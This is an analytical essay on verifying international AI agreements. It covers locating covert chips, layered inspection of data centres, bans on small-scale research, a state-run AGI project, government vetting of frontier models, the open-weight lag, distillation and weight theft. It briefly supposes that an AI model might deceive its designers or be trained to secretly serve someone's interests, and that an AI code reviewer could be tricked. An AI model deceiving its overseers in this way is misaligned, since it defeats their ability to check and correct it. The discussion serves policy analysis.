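The most detailed public estimate of what a cheating government could hide comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of chip production, locate existing chips, and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. *Plan A* estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains that most of the chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and that investigators would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

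The scenario's Covert Project Supplement considers how much computing China could hide if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. Assuming that both governments act competently, it estimates that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% range) without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence of cheating. The central estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later. The plan leaves 1.5% of chips untracked, which is close to the worst case in this range.

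One branch of the scenario gives the covert project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. Even with chips four times as efficient as the H100, the project would need about 160 MW. That is far more than could be hidden from satellites at one ordinary site, so the scenario has China hide the project under a hydroelectric dam. According to the scenario's calculations, a project with 1.5% of the world's computing would have so much less than the rest of the world that it would need more than a decade to reach an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones.

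The record of smuggling is a reason to doubt the upper end of the range. If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, about 3% of the world's AI computing had already evaded American controls by the end of 2025, more than twice the supplement's 1.4%. The figures are not directly comparable because the supplement assumes much stricter enforcement and counts only chips that China could keep for a secret project. The supplement also says that members of its team had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team remains very uncertain.

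Another objection came from a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement, who argued that researchers might discover a method so efficient that a dangerous AI could run on modest hardware, in which case the hidden 1% would be ample. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, replied that the plan would slow research on better methods and let progress come mostly from additional chips. A covert project can copy a new method it learns of, but it cannot copy chips. The plan would make companies publish their research, which should reduce their incentive to invest in it, although one author has conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

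Another reader doubted that governments could regulate research well enough, and imagined an overworked agency of 200 people arguing for months over whether a foreign company had published enough details. The reader preferred destroying the machines and factories that make chips, arguing that governments are better at controlling physical objects. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but said it could make hidden chips more valuable. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips would bring little advantage in a world with hundreds of millions of them, but might be very valuable if nobody else had any. The danger of failing to detect a site therefore depends on how much computing power the agreement leaves everyone else.

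Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that even perfect monitoring would not settle who keeps the technological lead or who may inspect data centres linked to the military. Governments could reduce the inspection problem by keeping AI data centres out of sensitive military sites, as Scher and Thiergart recommend, so that inspectors would not have to enter those sites to see the chips. But a government that wanted to protect its AI work from spies or bombs might prefer to build there.

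### Checking what known chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must still find out what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this task into checking that declared work was what the owner claimed and checking that there was no undeclared work. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could eventually be enough on its own.

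| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a protected record of what it has run | Some features exist, but a determined state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research and new equipment |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure power use, and inspectors repeat part of the declared work | Needs research and new equipment |
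| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Ready to set up |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready to set up |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | In use |

The technical layers could measure a site's work much more precisely than the human layers, but the human layers are available now. Baker and colleagues warn that determined states could probably evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but a proposed solution is much weaker evidence than equipment that has survived attempts to defeat it. They also cannot say how effective the human layers would be, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

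The sensors would help inspectors account for a data centre's chip use. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, or 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm 96% of its declared use, 288,000 chip-hours remain unexplained, enough for about 4 × 10²³ operations. That is below a limit of 10²⁴, but three such months would exceed it. Small accounting errors accumulate in the same way at a plutonium plant.

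To confirm the declared use, inspectors could rerun a random sample of the work on computers that both sides trust and check that the results match. Each government would have to believe that these computers had no hidden flaws and would not leak its secrets. Scher and Thiergart think that building them might take years of collaboration.

A simpler approach is to make forbidden work impractical. A model needs only a slow connection to send text to its users, but chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data. Inspectors could let chips communicate freely within groups of, for example, 128 and limit the speed of every connection outside the group. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to the owner's code, but inspectors would have to visit regularly to check that nobody had added a cable. Future training methods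 might also need less communication, which would weaken the restriction.

Chips could also help show where they are. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places and sign each answer with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds there and back must come from within 1,500 km of the server. Because this would not reveal the exact building, governments might be more willing to accept it. But anyone who extracted the key could use it to answer from somewhere else. Until chips protect their keys better, inspectors can count the chips in person and install cameras, starting as soon as governments let them in.

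More ambitious devices would sit beside each chip in a tamper-proof case and check that the chip's memory matched the declared work. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort to build and install the equipment. These estimates count from the start of such an effort, so a later start would delay verification.

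Koopmanschap and Barten regard switching off all the chips as a reliable last resort, because inspectors can confirm that a chip has no power even if they cannot tell what it was doing. A shutdown would be expensive, since the same chips also serve ordinary customers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden sites to remain the harder problem, because monitors have to find them first and smaller sites produce weaker signs of their presence.

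### Research that fits on one server

Controlling large data centres would not stop people from inventing better AI methods. In a 2025 study, Peter Barnett found that developers had needed less than eight H100-equivalents of computing for about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (cited in Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). Eight H100s fit in one server and draw about 10 kilowatts. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such server in the world.

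That finding may overstate what a small hidden group could achieve. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need much more computing to find out which are useful. Some of the most important innovations also bring a large benefit only at a large scale. A group with one server could propose many improvements but might need someone with a data centre to test them. The study also counts innovations equally, so it does not show that half of the progress came from the small experiments.

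If sensors cannot detect the research, monitors have to learn about it from people. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models, few enough that monitoring them is imaginable. Scher expects that criminalising the research would reduce total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative. Most researchers and companies would obey the law and investors would withdraw their money, which would leave fewer people to watch.

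The paper lists 28 ways to support a ban on certain AI research, several of which already exist in other fields. The SEC, the American financial regulator, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff and lets governments demand an inspection of any site, though no government has yet done so. Governments could copy these arrangements for AI without new technology, but they would need laws, staff and, for foreign sites, a treaty.

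*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests interviews, audits of documents and training records, and possibly code reviews at AI companies that admit inspectors. Scher would add resident auditors, advance registration of research plans, and signed statements that no banned research is under way. The statements would come from at least five employees in different divisions, because each additional signatory is another person who might refuse to lie.

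Code reviews make the disclosure problem especially serious, because a leading company's training code is among its most valuable secrets. One proposal is to have an AI system read the code and report only whether it breaks the rules. Programmers already use AI tools to look for bugs and security flaws, and some of these might be adaptable. But inspectors would need to know that the system had read all of the code and that nobody had tricked it. Nobody has yet shown that such a review would work against a company or government that was trying to deceive it.

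Lie detection is also unproven. The CIA and the NSA require their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening people. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, confidence by 2040 that no covert project exists depends partly on better lie detectors. Without them, interviewers will have to look for contradictions between different people's accounts, as inspectors did in Iraq.

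A small project is much less likely to produce a whistleblower. A group of 50 would have only about a 22% chance of a leak within five years, under the same assumptions that gave a nuclear programme of 300 people nearly an 80% chance. Some projects might also need fewer people in future, because developers are automating AI research. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers. Monitoring them would also raise fewer privacy objections, so inspectors at a declared data centre could read everything its AI systems wrote and look for banned research. Inspectors could not do this at a hidden site, where automation would also leave fewer people who might reveal the project.

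## Whether frontier AI could be confined to state or closed laboratories

The American government could keep nuclear bomb design in its own laboratories because it was the only customer and controlled the uranium. Frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, come from companies that sell them to the public. To contain their development, a government would have to close an existing market and then hope that developers in other countries could not catch up.

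### Proposals for a state-run project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work, its top recommendation of the year. The commission wanted to give AI and data centre companies long government contracts, so its plan was closer to Lockheed's development of the F-117 under contract than to the government laboratory at Los Alamos.

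Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated for Epoch AI how much computing power an American national AI project could gather. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American national output and the Apollo programme 0.8%, equivalent to about $122 billion and $244 billion a year today. Three years of spending at Apollo's level would buy enough chips to do about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations in a 100-day training run. A second estimate, based on projected Nvidia sales in America and the assumption that the project would take over most of the chips, gave about 27 million H100-equivalents and 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Berg and Ho settled on a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4 and some two years ahead of the existing trend.

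The two estimates are similar because American companies were already on course to spend about $230 billion a year on this hardware. A national project on this scale would therefore mostly redirect private spending. Berg and Ho calculate that pooling the chips alone would give the project four to five times as much computing as the largest single developer. They also warn that very large training runs first need a series of smaller experiments, which extra money would not speed up much, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips.

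Berg and Ho put the project's power needs at 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They assume that the chips run at 40% of their top speed. If they reduced the power by the same proportion, the real figure could be up to two and a half times as high, because chips that are waiting for data still draw much of their full power. By either figure the project could not be secret. The Army hid the purpose of Oak Ridge, but that would not work here because everyone knows what millions of AI chips are for.

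*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the American government could run such a project, but does not endorse the idea. The Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, might allow officials to impose contracts on AI companies and control who gets chips. The companies would stay in private hands but could no longer train frontier models on their own. Lawyers disagree about whether the act permits this without approval from Congress or the courts.

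Under this design, a board of technical experts would have legal power to block the training of a new model, and both staff and leaders could halt work in an emergency. Staff could dissent through a representative who kept their names secret. Urgent warnings would travel through a system like CRITIC, an American intelligence alert system that in its first year cut the time for alerts to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. These features would replace some of the outside scrutiny that a closed project loses. That scrutiny matters more for AI than it did for the atomic bomb, which General Groves developed with seven congressmen informed, because an AI model might deceive its designers.

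### What a government would gain and lose

The best argument for a state project is security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that companies may be unable to keep a determined state from stealing their models without government help. A single project could also pause more easily. A company that stops because it finds its model is dangerous has to worry that its competitors will carry on. A national project would not have to worry about domestic competitors, though it would still have to worry about China.

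Closing the market would be expensive because the government would have to replace what customers now pay. Those customers would also lose access to the models or have to use old ones.

A brief US government ban showed how containment might affect the workforce. On 12 June 2026 the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after officials identified weaknesses that might allow misuse. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company switched both models off for everyone the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A state project that required security clearances would permanently exclude many of the same people, and some would join foreign competitors.

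The ban also gave allies a reason to build their own models. The European Union had just negotiated access to Mythos and lost it within days. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called the power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said the Union needed its own AI.

A monopoly would also concentrate power. Whoever ran the project would control the most capable AI in the country, with no competitor to compare it with, and Hastings-Woodhouse lists an attempted power grab by insiders among the emergencies to plan for. Rivals might try to sabotage the project or threaten to attack it as it neared its goal. A project that moved American AI forward by two years would give China a strong reason to start its own, so centralising might end the race between companies but speed up the race between countries.

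### What companies and officials already hold back

Some containment already exists. Companies use models internally before releasing them, and Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses with models unavailable to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Within the government, the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had the model, but the agency that protects civilian networks did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

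Anthropic kept this class of model off the market only briefly. In June it released Fable 5, a version of the same class with more safeguards; Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards removed, goes to vetted groups (Nextgov, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026). A company can hold a model back for a few months so that others can fix their software, but it still has to pay for the model.

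The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, makes official vetting formally voluntary. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models. But developers cannot opt out of the classified assessment, and officials may not tell them the result, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out.

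In practice, officials have more influence than the order suggests. The Commerce Department lifted the June restrictions after less than three weeks, once Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on procedures for future models. The department kept the right to reimpose them. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. Given these examples, a company might well treat a voluntary request as mandatory.

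VandeHei reported on 6 December 2026 that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them. VandeHei also wrote that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but did not name them or explain why. The NSA's later denial, which Barrett reported, was a response to reports about cryptography research, so it does not settle whether the agency has delayed particular models. If VandeHei is right, the vetting is itself a fairly deep secret, because the public knows that a testing programme exists but cannot tell how often it changes or stops a release.

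Test results may also be becoming less public. In June a senator wrote to the government about reports that officials had told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

These measures restrict who can use a finished model, but they do not stop a company from developing the next one, as Chatham House notes. The programme also has a large gap. In August the White House told developers that the programme would not cover open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

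### How quickly others catch up

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly released closed model matched its score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which one of Anthropic's models had reached 93 days before 3 December. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

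The lag has risen and fallen without a clear trend. Raschka gives 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 at its release in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out in December.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably a better guide to general ability, because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months in October 2026, before Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

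On 8 December Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a more direct comparison, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The institute found that the two models did about equally well at breaking into three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 in June because of this skill, and five months later anyone could download a model with roughly the same ability. The institute adds that users can remove such a model's safeguards and that its developer cannot recall it.

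Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* concludes from earlier progress in open-weight models that there is little point in arguing over who may use Mythos. That goes too far, because five months is long enough to repair a lot of software. But it is very short for a monopoly. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, even with Soviet spies at Los Alamos.

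These figures may understate what strict containment could achieve. They measure the lag behind models that companies sell, which rivals can learn from. A state project that sold and published nothing would be harder to follow. The figures also leave out models that companies have not released. If a company uses a model privately for two months before selling it, a competitor that is three months behind the public version is five months behind the company. Nobody outside the companies knows how large this extra lead usually is.

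### Copying, break-ins and insiders

When a company sells access to a model, competitors can collect the model's answers in bulk and train their own models to imitate them, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Developers can block suspicious accounts, but they cannot easily distinguish slow, sustained copying from heavy legitimate use. A closed project with no customers would avoid this problem, but it would have no revenue.

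Others have broken in or worked from the inside, and some may have gone undetected. In 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their research, but not the systems that held the models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working for companies in China.

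Stealing a finished model is more valuable than stealing a bomb design was. Klaus Fuchs's description of the bomb left Soviet engineers with years of work, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights can run it as soon as enough chips are available. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It fits on a pocket-sized drive and could be sent over a connection of one gigabit a second in a little over two hours. If a company limited the connection to one megabit a second, the transfer would take about three months, giving security staff much longer to notice it. But the thief would have only that model and would not necessarily know how to build the next one.

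State security would help most with protecting model weights, which are specific files in known places. It would help less with protecting ideas about how to train models, because researchers carry these in their heads and others may discover them independently.

### Why a short lag does not prove a leak

If a rival reaches the same ability three months later, test scores alone can't establish that it stole something. They measure only what a model can do, and the rival may have read published papers, hired experienced staff, used more computing power or had the same idea. GCHQ and MIT, for example, found the same cipher without any leak.

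It is hard to tell how far Chinese AI progress depends on copying American models. American companies strengthened their defences against distillation in 2026, and for about two months afterwards Chinese developers released no flagship models. Many people took this as a sign that the Chinese models had depended on copying. In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was close behind the leading American models. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, calls it the most direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese progress rests entirely on distillation. Moonshot had credited the previous version to its own changes to the model's architecture.

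Neither inference is safe. Two months is a short gap between major releases for any company. But Moonshot could have collected answers before the defences improved, or found a way around them. It also has an obvious interest in taking the credit. The architecture may be original even if some of the training data was not.

Better evidence of a leak would be something a rival would be unlikely to produce independently, such as identical code or the same pointless mistake. Mapmakers used to add invented streets to their maps so that they could detect copying. Such evidence would show only that one particular thing had been copied, not how much it had helped. A long lag does not prove that secrets are safe either, since a thief may lack the chips to use what was stolen.

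### One model for soldiers and civilians

Armed forces mostly adapt commercial AI models instead of building their own. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August 2026 that the agency wanted access to "all the models". Defense One explains that access could mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy inside a government network, or testing it against classified systems.

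Current and former officials told The New York Times that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Anthropic gave the same class of model to companies so they could repair their own software. Both uses require the same skill, but they differ in which networks the model can reach, what data it receives, which requests it will refuse and what the user does with its findings.

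The Pentagon and Anthropic argued over permissions of this kind early in 2026. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the department wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the decision. The dispute was about the terms on which the department could use an existing model, so neither side needed a different one to get what it wanted.

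Some military systems are easier to distinguish from civilian ones. A program that guides a drone may be small and trained on military images, and OpenAI offered government offices GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of a general model adapted for security work. But an inspector who examined the weights of a large general model would learn little about whether an army was using it. The inspector would need records of who gave the model which data and tools, which an army would be reluctant to hand over.

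The overlap also makes it hard for a government to contain military use without restricting civilian use. When the Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5. On 30 June, the day the department lifted the restrictions, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Unlike nuclear warheads, which no government has allowed to be sold commercially, Fable 5 was back on sale around the world the next day.

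### Making the research public

The opposite approach is to publish AI research so that no company or government can hide a breakthrough. The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes this as "total research transparency". Everyone could see anything that a company's AI researchers can see, such as training code or the results of experiments, and anyone could run the same experiments. The companies would still protect customers' data, and they would secure the weights so that even their own researchers could not read them directly.

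The blog Planned Obsolescence argues this from the experience of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour and employs the blog's author. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR sent companies questions that each had to relate clearly to that risk, and it could not simply ask them to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner about any doors that might be unlocked.

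If everyone could see the research, outsiders would not have to know in advance what to ask. Scientists could agree more quickly on which practices were dangerous. Researchers at competing companies, who have the expertise and the motive, could point out rule-breakers. It would also be harder to train a model to secretly serve someone's interests, which matters if governments and armies come to depend on the model.

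The author concedes that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The companies would therefore have a strong reason to oppose the plan.

Openness would also not bind a covert project, which could read everything that others published while keeping its own discoveries secret, so Plan A still depends on finding nearly all of the chips. Some results would be dangerous to publish, such as a working method for breaking the encryption that banks still use, so even an open system would need someone to decide on exceptions.

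The author expects governments will probably have to settle for outside auditors, ideally working inside the companies. METR has tried this on a small scale. In its first exercise, one employee spent three weeks inside a company and could not tell even a manager at METR what was going on there.
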